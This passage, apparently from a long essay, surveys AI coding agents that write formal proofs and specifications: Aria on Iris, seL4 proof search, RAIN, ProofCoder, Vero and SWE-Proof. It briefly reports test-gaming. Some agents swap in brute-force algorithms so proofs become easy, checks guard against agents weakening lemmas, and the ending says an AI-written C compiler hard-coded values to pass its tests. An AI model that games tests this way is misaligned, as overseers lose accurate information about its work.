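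The specifications have no independent check either. If a function has several callers, Ding and colleagues combine their needs by accepting any caller's precondition and requiring every caller's postcondition. Suppose one caller in the bank's code needs the fee to be 1 for transfers below 100, and another needs it to be 2 for larger transfers. Taken literally, the rule would require a single fee to be both 1 and 2. Ding and colleagues say that the rule only illustrates the idea and that a model does the actual merging, so the result depends on the model's judgement.

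FM-Agent also drops a possibly real bug if ten attempts at a test fail, and it does not handle concurrency. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot ensure soundness and present it as a complement to formal verifiers. Still, finding 522 bugs in two days is useful for systems that have no formal specification and would otherwise only be tested.

### Faults outside the chosen property

One objection to all these methods is that they check for faults that are easy to define, while the serious faults are of other kinds. The original transfer function has no memory errors, so it could pass a check for them and still let Alice create money. The iToken attacker used the same kind of fault. In the Rust contest, contributors found two bugs in the functions that process several numbers at once, but they used random testing, not proof.

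AWS's survey offers some support for the objection. It lists metastable failures among the most important reasons cloud systems become unavailable. It also cites a 2014 study of distributed systems in which 92% of catastrophic failures began when the software mishandled a nonfatal error. A model or proof that leaves out such errors would not cover the code that responds to them.

A team can choose which narrow properties to check by looking at the harm past faults have done. Facebook did this with Zoncolan, which analyses the 100 million lines of code behind its website. Zoncolan's developers listed serious security incidents and asked how an analysis could have caught each one. Most of the incidents that could still recur followed one pattern, in which data from an untrusted user reached a sensitive operation. Zoncolan tracks such data through the whole codebase in under 30 minutes. Distefano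 and colleagues report that it detected 43.3% of severe security bugs, more than either manual reviews or rewards for outside researchers.

That figure comes from the company itself and counts only known bugs, but it still shows that a narrow property can cover a large share of the serious faults in a very large system. This works for faults that many programs have in common, because one team can define the property for everyone. A general tool cannot check a rule specific to one program, such as a bank ledger's rule that a transfer must not create money, until someone who knows the ledger writes the rule down.

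## How far coding agents can write the proofs

Once somebody has written down a ledger's rules, specialists may still need months to prove that the code obeys them. Several people expect AI systems to take over that work. Martin Kleppmann, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, predicted in 2025 that AI would bring formal verification into the mainstream. De Moura makes a similar case in his 2026 essay. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, wants to go further and use machine-written proofs to keep advanced AI systems under control. They emphasise different things, but the argument they share needs four premises:

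1. The labour of writing proofs is the main thing that stops people from verifying software.
2. AI systems will supply that labour.
3. A proof checker rejects every bad proof, so nobody has to read the proofs.
4. People can state what they want from a program more easily than they can write the program.

### How much of the cost is proof

seL4 fits the first premise well. If its two proofs had been free, the total effort would have fallen from 13.7 person-years to 2.7, leaving out the reusable tools.

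The premise is true mainly of software that already has a clear and stable specification. Even if agents had written the proofs, AWS would still have had to test and validate its new authorisation engine, and that work took a third of the effort. Galois had no agreed definition of PDF to prove a viewer correct against.

Proof labour also includes working out what to prove. The seL4 team had to discover their invariants before they could prove them, and an agent might be good at proving a lemma but bad at working out which lemma it needs. Most experiments with AI provers have tested only whether they can prove lemmas that people had already stated.

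### Lemmas that experts had already stated

In the most complete result so far, from July 2026, a coding agent proved all 4,257 lemmas in the four core modules of Iris, a Rocq library of separation logic for concurrent programs. Researchers have used Iris to verify parts of Rust's standard library, file systems and hypervisors, and proving a single difficult lemma in it can take an expert days. Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, removed the human proofs of these lemmas and kept the statements. Their system, Aria, then had Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, write new proofs.

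Aria does not prescribe a method for finding proofs. It runs a loop around the agent:

1. The agent receives the name of a lemma, reads the source files and writes a complete proof.
2. Rocq checks the file step by step. Aria stops any step that runs for more than 300 seconds.
3. If a step fails, Aria returns the line, the error message and the goal that remained at that point.
4. The agent revises its proof in the same conversation, so it can build on its earlier attempts. It may retry up to 30 times.

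Aria also confirms that the agent has not dropped or weakened the lemma, because a file without the lemma would pass Rocq's check too.

The agent proved 79.2% of the lemmas at the first attempt. One lemma needed 28 of the 30 retries allowed, and the slowest took nearly five hours. The whole run used about 380 hours of the model's time, and nobody intervened after it started. The same method proved all 217 lemmas that Kan and colleagues took from a safety proof for Rust's standard libraries. It also proved all 318 lemmas in a library about regular languages, of which earlier AI provers had proved about one in eight.

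The choice of model mattered more as proofs grew longer. With Kimi K2.6, an open model, Aria proved all 40 lemmas in one file but took about seven times as long as with Claude. Elsewhere, Kimi often failed to prove lemmas that needed more than about 50 lines, even after 30 retries, while Claude wrote working proofs of more than 200 lines.

This is strong evidence that a coding agent can prove the lemmas of an expert library. But the people who built Iris had already spent more than a decade choosing its definitions, finding statements that were both true and useful, and arranging the lemmas so that each follows from earlier ones in a manageable number of steps. With this work already done, the model took about five minutes per lemma on average.

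Another experiment by Kan and colleagues suggests that this division into lemmas matters. Three parts of Iris contain 49 lemmas in Rocq, and a Lean version of the same material has 72 smaller ones. Aria proved 75.5% of the Rocq lemmas and 90.3% of the Lean lemmas on the first attempt. The proof assistants also differ, so the smaller lemmas may not explain the whole gap.

### Counting theorems and counting lines

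A success rate per theorem can hide how much work is left. Suppose nine lemmas have one-line proofs and a tenth has a 91-line proof. A system that proves only the first nine has a success rate of 90%, but those nine proofs make up only 9 of the 100 lines.

*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, March 2026) reports a system that proved 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark drawn from the proofs of the seL4 kernel. (The paper also lists 2,167 successes and 692 failures, which would make the rate about 76%.) The theorems it proved account for only 36.2% of the lines in the benchmark's human proofs. The system succeeded on about 20% of the 393 theorems whose human proofs are longer than 10 lines.

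The system is a search program, not a coding agent. A small language model, trained on 26,081 other seL4 theorems, proposes many possible next steps. Isabelle tries them, and other tools discard goals that have counterexamples. The search continues from the most promising goals. If it runs out of attempts, it passes the remaining goals to Isabelle's automatic solvers. Those solvers alone proved 40.3% of the theorems, so the language model and the search contributed a lot.

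When He and colleagues examined failed proof searches step by step, they found that about 61% of the errors came from steps that named a nonexistent lemma, method or constant. Most failed searches progressed for more than 10 steps before running out of attempts, so the system usually got well into a long proof without finishing it.

He and colleagues also estimate that the system would save experts 71.1% of their effort if a person began each proof and the system completed it. This estimate gives every theorem equal weight, however long its proof. It also assumes that the person starts with exactly the lines that appear in the finished human proof, so it leaves out the time people spend on failed approaches.

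### Two agents from autumn 2026

*RAIN* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, October 2026) describes a coding agent built for Rocq. When a step fails, RAIN shows the model the goal and assumptions just before that step. It also temporarily skips the failed branch of the proof so that Rocq can report errors in later branches at the same time. Using DeepSeek-v4-flash, a cheap model, RAIN proved 91 of 100 randomly chosen theorems from open-source Rocq projects on the first try, with a 30-minute limit for each. An older system, PALM, proved 61 of the 93 theorems it could process, even with 40 tries.

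General-purpose agents did about as well as RAIN. With GPT-5.4, RAIN proved 95 of the theorems at least once in ten attempts, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex proved 96. RAIN's main advantage was price. It cost about 52 cents per theorem, compared with 62 cents for Codex. With the DeepSeek model, it cost 1.4 cents, compared with 2.8 cents for Claude Code.

RAIN also did worse on long proofs. With the DeepSeek model, it succeeded in 95.7% of attempts at theorems whose human proofs had 30 steps or fewer, but in only 51.8% of attempts at the 11 theorems with longer proofs. Repeated attempts help because Rocq can check whether each one works, and RAIN proved nine of the 11 at least once in ten attempts. If every attempt had an independent 51.8% chance of success, ten attempts would almost certainly include one that worked, so the two theorems RAIN never proved were probably much harder for it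 than the others.

Afonso, Lynce and colleagues (*ProofCoder*, 2026) tested an agent in November on 280 lemmas that nobody had designed as convenient proof steps. A tool had generated them from people's annotations of what should hold at various points in C programs. Two hundred came from a competition for verification tools and 80 from Linux kernel code, such as functions that copy strings. In its best configuration, ProofCoder proved 60% of the lemmas, while AutoRocq, the previous best agent, proved 47% at about twice the cost.

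One of the lemmas concerns a loop over an array. It assumes that every entry before position i fits in 32 bits, and that entry i does too. The task is to prove that entry j fits whenever j ≤ i. ProofCoder first applied the assumption about the earlier entries, which works only if j < i. When Rocq rejected the attempt, ProofCoder split the proof into two cases, j < i and j = i, and completed both. AutoRocq found the same split. The assumption about entry i settles the second case, but AutoRocq missed this because it did not expand a defined term in the assumption. It kept trying other steps until it ran out of budget.

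The 60% may understate what ProofCoder can do, because nobody knows whether all 200 lemmas can be proved. Afonso and colleagues chose the largest lemmas from the competition, and earlier systems had proved only 88 of them.

### Whether the models had seen the proofs before

Iris, seL4 and many Rocq projects are public, so their proofs may have been in the models' training data. Kan and colleagues blocked their agent's access to the internet and the project's version history. They argue that the agent did not reproduce memorised proofs, because its proofs differed from the originals except in trivial cases. This is weak evidence, since a model could reword a proof it had learned. Their 72 Lean lemmas had no earlier Lean proofs, but the model could have been trained on Rocq proofs of the same material.

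The seL4 results give a better reason to doubt that recall of published proofs explains much of the models' success. Without the search and other tools, DeepSeek v3.2, a general model with no special training on seL4, proved only 5.5% of a sample of 200 theorems, even though their proofs were public. The specially trained model had learned from other theorems in the same project, which gave it a different advantage. He et al. therefore kept three parts of the project out of its training, and the system still proved 69.8% of the theorems from those parts.

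RAIN provides the cleanest test, using 100 theorems from Parcas, a Rocq project that first appeared online on 29 May 2026, five weeks after the release of the DeepSeek model that RAIN used. RAIN proved 98 of them at least once in ten attempts, and 93.3% of all attempts succeeded, slightly better than on the older projects. The model could hardly have memorised these proofs, though it may have learned common proof patterns from similar work.

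### Vero's 43 repositories

In August 2026, Ye and colleagues published results from Vero, which requires agents to find the intermediate lemmas themselves. Each of its 43 repositories is a Lean project with several modules that supplies the data types, the type of each function and the specifications. In one version of the task, the agent writes the functions and proves that they meet the specifications. In the other, it receives working functions and writes only the proofs.

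Ye and colleagues translated 13 of the repositories from verified projects in other languages and 30 from Python libraries for tasks such as finding routes, wrapping text and handling internet addresses. The repositories contain 743 functions and 2,705 specifications in total. An agent counts as completing a repository only if it proves every specification, because code that the agent wrote itself may violate a specification it left unproved.

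People reviewed all the specifications, but some were still wrong. While Vero was in development, agents could submit a proof that a specification was false or impossible to satisfy, and this exposed 38 faulty specifications in nine repositories. In one case, a specification required a function to accept "=" as padding, but another required it to reject every character between "9" and "A" in ASCII, which includes "=". Ye and colleagues corrected all 38 before the final tests.

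Each agent had 90 minutes per repository. The last two columns of the table are for the version in which agents wrote both code and proofs.

| Agent | Completed, writing code and proofs | Completed, writing only proofs | Specifications proved | Cost per completed repository |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.5, extra-high reasoning effort | 27 | 25 | 87.3% | $106 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 10 | 59.5% | $248 |
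| Codex with GPT-5.5, default effort | 2 | 6 | 65.0% | $464 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | 2 | 46.9% | $317 |

The costs are approximate because more than half of the spending is estimated. The scores are from August 2026, and newer models may do better. GPT-5.5 at its default effort proved more specifications than Claude Opus 4.8 but completed fewer repositories, so the two measures can rank agents differently.

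The programs were also small for repositories. GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort typically wrote about 65 lines of code and 1,077 lines of proof. Vero has no concurrent programs and, like the KVerus experiments, does not test maintenance.

### Why 87% of the specifications was not enough

The best agent's failures were concentrated in certain repositories. It completed 27 of the 43, and three in which it proved nothing account for 176 of its 343 failures. The repositories average about 63 specifications. If the agent's failures, 12.7% of all specifications, had been spread at random, it would have completed a repository of that size about once in 5,000 tries.

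As one repository shows, the hard specifications concern every state that the system can reach, or every sequence of calls. The repository contains a piggy bank, a small blockchain program that accepts deposits until its owner smashes it. All four agents proved the same 17 of its 23 specifications and failed on the same six, in both versions of the task. The 17 concern a single call, such as the rule that only the owner can smash the bank. One of the six requires the balance that the piggy bank records to equal the money it holds whenever no payments from it are waiting.

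Proving a property of all reachable states usually takes induction, as it did for the ledger's total. Often the property is too weak for this, and the agent has to find a stronger one. In arithmetic, for example, the sum of the first n odd numbers is always a perfect square, as in 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. Knowing only that the sum so far is a perfect square is not enough to prove that the next sum is one too. If the first three odd numbers had added to 16, adding the next one, 7, would give 23, which is not a square. The stronger claim that the sum is exactly n² is easier to prove, because adding the next odd number, 2n + 1, gives n² + 2n + 1, which is (n + 1)².

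In a repository for a contract that stores deposits in a tree, GPT-5.5 had to prove that processing a batch of deposits gives the same result as processing them one at a time. Induction on that statement fails because each step also requires the intermediate state to be valid. GPT-5.5 found and proved a stronger statement combining five facts, including that the state stays valid and the tree keeps its height, and derived the specification from it. Its proofs for the repository's 79 specifications ran to 6,052 lines and included 99 lemmas of its own.

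Agents that completed a repository usually built a library of reusable lemmas. Across all agents and both versions of the task, 82 runs completed a repository. In half of those runs, more than 70% of the lines of proof were in lemmas the agent had invented. In 80 of the 82, at least one lemma helped to prove two or more specifications. A missing lemma can therefore block many specifications. Ye and colleagues found that the unproved specifications in a repository typically depended on a few missing invariants.

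Proving some specifications takes a chain of lemmas, each depending on another. Ye and colleagues measured these chains in repositories that GPT-5.5 had completed at extra-high effort with the code supplied, then checked how often the same specifications succeeded in the other runs. The success rate fell from 83.9% for specifications that needed no extra lemma to 50.6% for those with chains of four or more when agents wrote both code and proofs, and from 80.1% to 39.1% when they wrote only proofs. These figures exclude the repositories that GPT-5.5 did not complete, which probably include many of the longest chains.

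The failure rate was 11.7 percentage points higher for specifications that called one function repeatedly and 14.9 points higher for those that used a supplied helper definition, which the agent then had to expand and reason about in the proof. Specifications that mentioned another module were hardly more likely to fail, so working across modules was not the main difficulty.

The time limit partly explains the weaker agents' results. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 were still working when time ran out, and they had not written any proof for about 78% of the specifications they left unproved. GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort had completed 25 of its 27 repositories after 45 minutes, so more time would probably have helped it less. For ten repositories, no agent finished the proofs in either version of the task. In one of these, which checks security certificates, the best agent proved 112 of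 119 specifications, and no other agent proved any of the remaining seven.

### Choosing code that is easy to prove

When agents could write their own code, they sometimes avoided a difficult proof by choosing a simpler algorithm. One repository assigns workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. The supplied code uses the Hungarian algorithm, which is efficient, but it takes some work to explain why it is correct. With this code, every agent proved 12 of the 19 specifications but none of the other seven, which were about optimal cost.

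When the agents could write the code themselves, three of the four wrote programs that try every possible assignment of workers to jobs and keep the cheapest. This almost obviously finds the best assignment, and all three agents proved all 19 specifications. But with 20 workers and 20 jobs, there are about 2.4 × 10^18 assignments, and a computer that tested a billion a second would need about 77 years. The Hungarian algorithm's running time grows only with about the cube of the number of workers. The programs still met the specifications, which set no requirement for speed.

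Ye and colleagues confirmed five cases in which an agent completed a repository by replacing the algorithm. Three involved this assignment problem. In the other two, the agents used a sorting function from Lean's standard library, which comes with its own lemmas. Using a library function like this is good engineering practice, so choosing code because it is easier to verify doesn't necessarily make a program worse.

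Agents rarely changed their code once the proofs became difficult, even though that could have helped. In a repository about polynomials, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote its own version of a function that removes leading zeros. It then needed a lemma to prove that its version gave the same results as the reference version, and it left attempts at this lemma in 16 files. Rewriting its function to match the reference version would have made the lemma trivial.

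Writing the code also gave agents more ways to fail. In a data compression repository, Claude Opus 4.8 proved 116 of 127 specifications when given working code. When it had to write the code itself, it left three functions empty, the project did not compile, and it received no credit for any specification.

### Cheaper proofs for larger programs

AI can now do much of the proof labour for programs like these cheaply. How much that helps with large systems depends on how fast proof effort grows with program size. If it grows with the square of size, as the evidence from seL4 tentatively suggests, then making proofs 100 times cheaper would let people verify programs ten times as large for the same money, or about 87,000 lines instead of seL4's 8,700.

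Linux has about 3,600 times as many lines as seL4. If proof effort grows with the square of code size, proving all of Linux with the effort spent on seL4 would require cutting the effort by a factor of about 13 million. If effort grew only in proportion to size, as it might in a program with clean internal boundaries, a factor of 3,600 would be enough. An agent that could find good boundaries and shared invariants might therefore help more with large systems than one that proved each stated lemma with less effort.

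## Checking an agent's code against what was asked

Vero gave its agents finished specifications, but a coding agent usually starts from a few sentences, such as "charge a fee of 1 for every transfer". The agent has to edit a program whose functions may call thousands of unverified others, and work out which parts of the program the request affects. Adding the bank's fee to transfer, the obvious function to change, also breaks the function that closes an account. An agent could write a complete specification of transfer, prove that the new code meets it, and still leave account closing broken.

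Most requests also concern a program that already exists. Lahiri points out that the intent behind such a request includes the current code and tests as well as the request's wording. Someone who asks for a fee to be added to a program also wants the rest of it to behave as before, but the request doesn't list those behaviors.

*Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) describes the problem in terms of sets. Let U be the set of programs that the user would accept. A program is correct if it belongs to U, but no tool can check this, because the request is ordinary text without a formal meaning. Someone has to translate the request into a specification. Let S be the set of programs that meet that specification. A verifier can establish that a program is in S, which can differ from U in two ways:

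- If some programs in U are missing from S, the specification is too strict, and correct code can fail verification.
- If S contains programs outside U, the specification is too loose, and wrong code can pass.

The paper assumes that a specification made from a good description rules out only programs the user would reject. A program that meets the specification may still be wrong. No proof can show that the specification matches what the user wants, because a proof would need a formal statement of both, so people can only collect evidence about how well they match.

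### From a bug report to a proof

In *SWE-PROOF*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to add a specification and a proof to every issue in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues, mostly bug reports, from 12 open-source Python projects. In the benchmark, each issue comes with the project's code from before the fix, the fix that the project adopted, and a set of hidden tests. An agent resolves an issue if its patch passes those tests.

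Their main example is a bug in matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. A user reported that the axis of one kind of histogram did not adjust to fit the whole plot, so part of the plot was cut off. The library was calculating the plot's limits from a simplified outline that left out some of the points. For this issue, the agents produced five things:

1. A specification. The result must be a box that contains every point of the outline, and each of its four sides must touch at least one point. If the outline has no points, there must be no box.
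2. An axiom. The new code calls an existing function that samples the outline and has a mode that keeps every point. The axiom states that this mode returns exactly the original list.
3. An implementation in Lean. It gets the full list of points, starts with a box around the first one, and widens the box as needed for each of the others.
4. A proof in Lean that this implementation meets the specification for every list of points, using the axiom.
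5. A Python patch that makes the same change in matplotlib.

Suppose the outline has the points (0, 0), (1, 3), (2, 5) and (3, 0). The correct box is 3 wide and 5 high. If the simplified outline leaves out (2, 5), the old code produces a box 3 high, which violates the specification because a point lies outside the box. Without the requirement about the sides, a box from −1,000 to 1,000 in each direction would be acceptable, and the histogram would look tiny inside it.

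The proof covers only the Lean code, so the guarantee also depends on three assumptions that nobody can prove. The specification has to match the issue, the axiom has to be true of the real sampling function, and the Lean implementation has to behave like the Python patch. Ma and colleagues tested the last two by running code. Across SWE-bench Verified, they compared their implementations with the repaired projects on 129.8 million inputs and found no disagreement. But an agent first had to translate the Lean implementations into Python to run them, and a mistake in translation could hide a difference. Ma and colleagues consider this translation the weakest part of their guarantee.

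Testing whether a specification matches the issue is harder, because an issue can't be run like a program. For this, the researchers relied on deliberately wrong programs and on AI auditors that looked for faults in each specification.

### Claude Opus 4.8 with and without a specification

Ma and colleagues then gave the 500 issues to Claude Opus 4.8. The ranges in the table cover three tools: Lean, the Python verifier Nagini, and Velvet, a language inside Lean that uses an automatic solver. For the last column, the agent's formal implementation also had to meet its specification, and at least two of three AI judges had to agree that the Python patch did the same thing. The two columns come from separate runs, so the score in the last column can be higher even though its test is stricter.

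| What the agent received besides the issue and code | Passed the hidden tests | Passed the tests, the proof and the judges |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.0% | Not applicable |
| A verifier, and instructions to write its own specification | 83.8–85.6% | 84.0–85.4% |
| The functions and files to change | 88.2% | 89.6–92.0% |
| A verifier and a correct specification | 94.0–96.2% | 93.6–95.0% |

Writing its own specification did not help the agent, probably because it worked from the same issue and code it already had, so any misunderstanding could end up in both the specification and the patch. With Nagini, it also used more input tokens per issue, about 438,000 compared with 200,000 for the unaided agent.

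A correct specification raised the agent's average score to 95.1%, but it also revealed which functions to change. Ma and colleagues argue that most of the gain came from the specification itself, because knowing the location alone raised the score only to 88.2%. However, over four runs with Nagini, the agent averaged 85.0% unaided, 92.3% with the location and 96.4% with the specification, which suggests that almost two thirds of the gain came from knowing where to edit. For the 71 fixes that changed more than one file, the specification and the location alone each raised the score from 66.5% to 86.3%.

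### What the agent's specifications left out

In a separate experiment, the agent received an issue and the code and had to write only a specification and a sample implementation that met it. Three AI auditors voted on five properties of each specification, which passed if most auditors accepted all five. On average, 56% passed, from 46.0% with Nagini to 61.4% with Lean. The table gives the average failure rate for each property. Some specifications failed more than one.

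| Property | Failed |
|---|---|
| The axioms are true of the real functions | 1.9% |
| The preconditions allow every input that correct code should handle | 3.1% |
| Correct code can meet the specification | 13.1% |
| Faulty versions of the functions it covers cannot meet it | 3.9% |
| It is faithful, meaning that it covers all the behaviour the issue is about | 42.5% |

The agent usually described the functions it covered quite well, but it covered too few of them. A specification of transfer that ignored account closing would have this fault. Proof caused little difficulty. In each of four repeated runs with Nagini, the sample implementation met the agent's own specification for at least 499 of the 500 issues.

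Whether a specification passed depended partly on chance. Over those four runs, the agent wrote an acceptable specification every time for 24% of the issues, in only some runs for 49%, and never for 28%. On another benchmark, *CodeSpecBench* (2026), which Ma and colleagues cite, the best model passed only 20.2% of the tasks that required specifications for code in whole repositories.

The 56% figure depends on the judgement of the language models that acted as auditors. They could run programs through the verifier and call the real functions, so they often had a concrete counterexample. In the Nagini runs, all three auditors agreed on whether the specification was faithful in 83% of cases. But the auditors were all instances of the same model, so they may have misread an issue in the same way.

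A model's verdict on a specification does carry some information about whether the patch is correct. Ma and colleagues had a stronger model audit the specifications that the agent had written with Nagini alongside its patches, without showing it the patches or the test results. When a specification passed the audit, its patch failed the hidden tests 2.1% of the time, compared with 22.3% when the specification failed. Differences in issue difficulty probably explain part of this gap. The audit also rejected 58% of the specifications whose patches passed the hidden tests, so an agent can often fix the code without being able to state everything the fix should do.

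### Patches that pass the tests and still differ from the fix

To check whether the hidden tests were missing mistakes, Ma and colleagues had an AI auditor examine the unaided agent's patches. For each patch that had passed, the auditor tried to write a new test that the project's own fix would pass and the agent's patch would fail. It overturned 134 of the 425 passing patches, or 31.5%, which lowered the pass rate from 85.0% to 58.2%. Ma and colleagues give the overturned share as 26.8%, but that is the drop in percentage points.

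A program ran each new test, so the overturned patches do behave differently from the project's fix. That doesn't always make them wrong, because a request can allow more than one result, as the request to remove duplicates from a list did. The auditors were supposed to discard tests of behaviour that the issue didn't require, but this again relied on a model's judgement. They may also have missed some faulty patches, so the true share could be higher or lower than 31%. The paper is also inconsistent, because one appendix says that nobody had run this experiment, while another lists one complete run.

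Ma and colleagues also tried specifications in structured English, with sentences of the form "when this happens, the system shall do that". Given a correct specification in this form, the agent passed the hidden tests on 97.8% of the issues. This was a higher share than with any of the formal specifications, so the agent evidently did not need formal notation to benefit from a precise description.

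Under the stricter scoring, the result for English specifications fell to 80.0%, while the average for formal ones hardly changed, at 94.2%. Ma and colleagues conclude that only formal specifications close the gap left by incomplete tests. But they scored the two groups differently. The formal submissions needed a proof and the judges' agreement. The patches written from English specifications had to withstand an auditor's search for counterexamples, which was not applied to the proved submissions. Ma and colleagues concede in an appendix that the comparison therefore does not show English to be a weaker way to specify behaviour.

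Some proved submissions might well have failed the same audit, because the formal specifications sometimes cover less than the English ones. One issue concerned Django, a framework for building websites, which should clear an object's identifier in memory after deleting its record from the database. A shortcut for simple deletions did not do this, and the fix was a single line. The Velvet specification requires only that the identifier be cleared and that the program report the right number of deletions. The Nagini version also requires the object to keep its identifier if the database refuses the deletion. Only the English version requires the program to clear the right attribute when a project has named its identifier something other than "id", so a proof against any of the formal versions would not rule out a patch that cleared the wrong attribute.

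### Faults in the hidden tests

The hidden tests also have faults. Some are too weak. For 345 of the 500 issues, only one test distinguishes the fixed code from the broken code, although many more tests usually check that the patch hasn't damaged something else. Other tests are too strict. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, described in The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The audit examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark) had tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, so their scores may partly reflect memory.

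In one SWE-Proof issue, the test conflicts with the request. The issue concerns a function in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The function returns a list of thresholds, and the issue proposed that none should be greater than 1. The project instead made the first threshold infinite, and the hidden test requires this, so an agent that followed the issue would fail.

This affects what "correct specification" means in SWE-Proof. The agents that wrote the specifications could see the project's fix and the hidden tests, and they adjusted each specification until code that met it should also pass the tests. The specification for the scikit-learn issue therefore had to mention infinity, which does not appear in the issue. Ma and colleagues document 11 issues with Lean, 17 with Nagini and 37 with Velvet in which the specification had to reveal more about the fix than the issue did. So some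 of the improvement from 85% to 95% may come from telling the agent about decisions it could not have known.

A specification is supposed to record decisions like these, but someone has to make them first, and in ordinary work there is no finished fix to copy them from. The experiment measures how much an agent benefits once the decisions exist, but Dodds argues that they don't exist for most systems.

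### Larger changes

Ma and colleagues repeated the experiment on SWE-bench Pro, where a typical fix changes 73.5 lines, compared with 7 in SWE-bench Verified. The issues are about the same length, so the agent has to infer much more from each one. The agents could build specifications in every format for 242 of the 266 Python tasks.

Here a correct formal specification did not help. The agent resolved 61.2% of the issues unaided, 55.8–59.9% with a correct formal specification, and 49.2–50.8% when it had to write its own. Ma and colleagues suggest that a specification of the core behaviour drew the agent's attention to one part of a large edit. With a correct English specification, the agent resolved 73.1%. The English specifications often cover more behaviour, because another requirement takes one sentence to mention in English but has to be modelled in a formal specification. For large changes,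 completeness may matter more to an agent than formality.

The auditor also overturned many more patches, lowering the unaided pass rate from 61.2% to 17.4%. In 72% of the patches that had passed the tests, it found a difference from the project's fix that it classed as relevant. Larger changes leave more room for both mistakes and reasonable differences in programmers' choices.

For 22 tasks, nobody could write a useful formal specification of this kind. Sixteen only moved or renamed code. The old and new versions compute the same values, so a precondition and postcondition about those values cannot distinguish them. Such a change can still break other code, for example if a file imports a function by its old name.

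### Testing a specification with wrong answers

No proof can show that a specification matches a request, but the specification itself can be tested. Lahiri describes one method that needs only a few examples of inputs with their correct outputs. The specification should accept each correct output and reject altered, incorrect versions of it. The share of altered outputs it rejects measures how tightly it constrains the result.

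Lahiri applies the method to a specification, written by GPT-4, for a function that finds the elements two lists have in common. It requires every number in the result to occur in both lists and forbids repeats. For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the correct result is [2, 3]. Here are four altered results:

| Altered result | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| [2, 3, 4] | Rejected | 4 is not in the first list |
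| [2, 2] | Rejected | 2 appears twice |
| [2] | Accepted | Nothing requires 3 to be there |
| [] | Accepted | An empty list breaks neither rule |

The specification rejects only half of the altered results, although expert reviewers had labelled it "strong". A version that requires a number to be in the result if and only if it occurs in both lists would reject the last two as well. The score depends on which alterations are chosen. Both versions accept [3, 2], which is a fault only if the user cares about the order.

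This method works before anyone has written the program, unlike the tool in *DafnyCert*, which alters working code. But it requires correct examples, which someone who knows what the user wants has to supply or approve.

When the task is to fix a reported bug, the specification should reject the existing code. Ma and colleagues required this of every formal specification in SWE-Proof. They also changed single operations in their correct implementations, and the specifications for both benchmarks rejected 99.2% of the 25,457 altered versions. To make sure that the specifications were not too strict, they included correct programs written in a different way.

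These tests don't address the most common fault, which is a specification that leaves out requested behaviour. Nearly all of the agent's specifications already rejected faulty versions of the functions they covered. To find missing behaviour, someone would have to break code that the specification doesn't cover. In the bank's program, they could break account closing and see whether any proof failed. If none did, either the specification had missed something or account closing had nothing to do with the request. Determining which would take a person, or a model that understood the request.

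### Asking the person who made the request

A program can also find the ambiguities in a request and show them to the user as examples. Lahiri describes a system called TiCoder, which works in four steps:

1. A language model writes several candidate programs and tests for the same request.
2. TiCoder looks for inputs on which the candidates give different results.
3. It shows the user an input with a possible result and asks whether that result is right. The user can answer yes, no or undefined.
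4. It discards the candidates that disagree with the answer and keeps the approved tests.

For the function that finds common elements, TiCoder might have the user decide whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user says no, it discards the candidate programs that keep duplicates. If each answer eliminated half of the remaining candidates, three would be enough to narrow eight to one.

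In a 2024 study with 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgements about AI-generated code rose from 40% to 84% when they used TiCoder. However, the study was small and used short benchmark problems. TiCoder also finds an ambiguity only if the candidate programs reflect different interpretations of the request. If every candidate omits account closing, TiCoder won't prompt the developer about it. Lahiri adds that generating many candidates takes a lot of computation for large pieces of code.

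Questions in ordinary language could cover more of the intended behavior, for example "What should happen when a customer closes an account that holds exactly 1?" The agents in SWE-Proof could run commands, call the verifier and submit their work, but they couldn't ask anyone questions, so the 56% reflects what an agent can infer from the issue and the code alone. In the scikit-learn case, a single question about the first threshold might have been enough. But a person has to spend time answering each question, and an agent that asked about every detail would save little work. Lahiri lists as an open problem how to rank such questions by the number of bugs their answers would prevent.

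Agents also need fewer answers when a detailed document already exists. Lahiri reports that 3DGen, a 2025 system, used several AI agents to turn the English text of internet standards into formal descriptions of 20 network formats. A tool then generated parsers from these descriptions, with proofs that each parser matches its description. The standards are much more precise than a typical issue, and the descriptions cover only the data's format.

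### Comparing independent specifications

Comparing specifications that several agents wrote separately can also reveal omissions. Reading the four specifications of the Django fix side by side raises useful questions, such as whether an object should keep its identifier if the deletion fails. Ding and colleagues similarly found the missing keyword in the C compiler CCC by checking the code against what its callers needed.

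In SWE-Proof, the formal specifications for an issue usually covered the same part of the project. Ma and colleagues could compare the files covered by all three formal versions for 289 issues, and the files were the same in 84.4% of them. However, the agents that wrote the specifications had seen the project's fix, which would make agreement more likely.

Agents that had not seen the fix varied much more, so comparing their attempts could be more useful. In the four repeated runs with Nagini, 72% of the issues had at least one specification that passed the audit, compared with about half in a single run. An agent that could reliably recognise the best of its four attempts would do much better. Ma and colleagues used these runs to measure variation and did not try to combine the specifications. Comparison would also not reveal an omission shared by all four attempts, and for 28% of the issues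 none of the four was acceptable.

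## When one agent writes the code, the specification and the proof

In SWE-Proof, the agents that produced a correct specification had already seen the project's fix. A coding agent at work would usually have to write the specification as well as the code and the proof. Relying on the result assumes that nobody needs to read a checked proof. De Moura argues strongly for this in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*. He says that a C compiler that Anthropic's AI agents wrote in two weeks contains hard-coded values to satisfy its tests, whereas a proof "cannot be gamed" because it covers every input.

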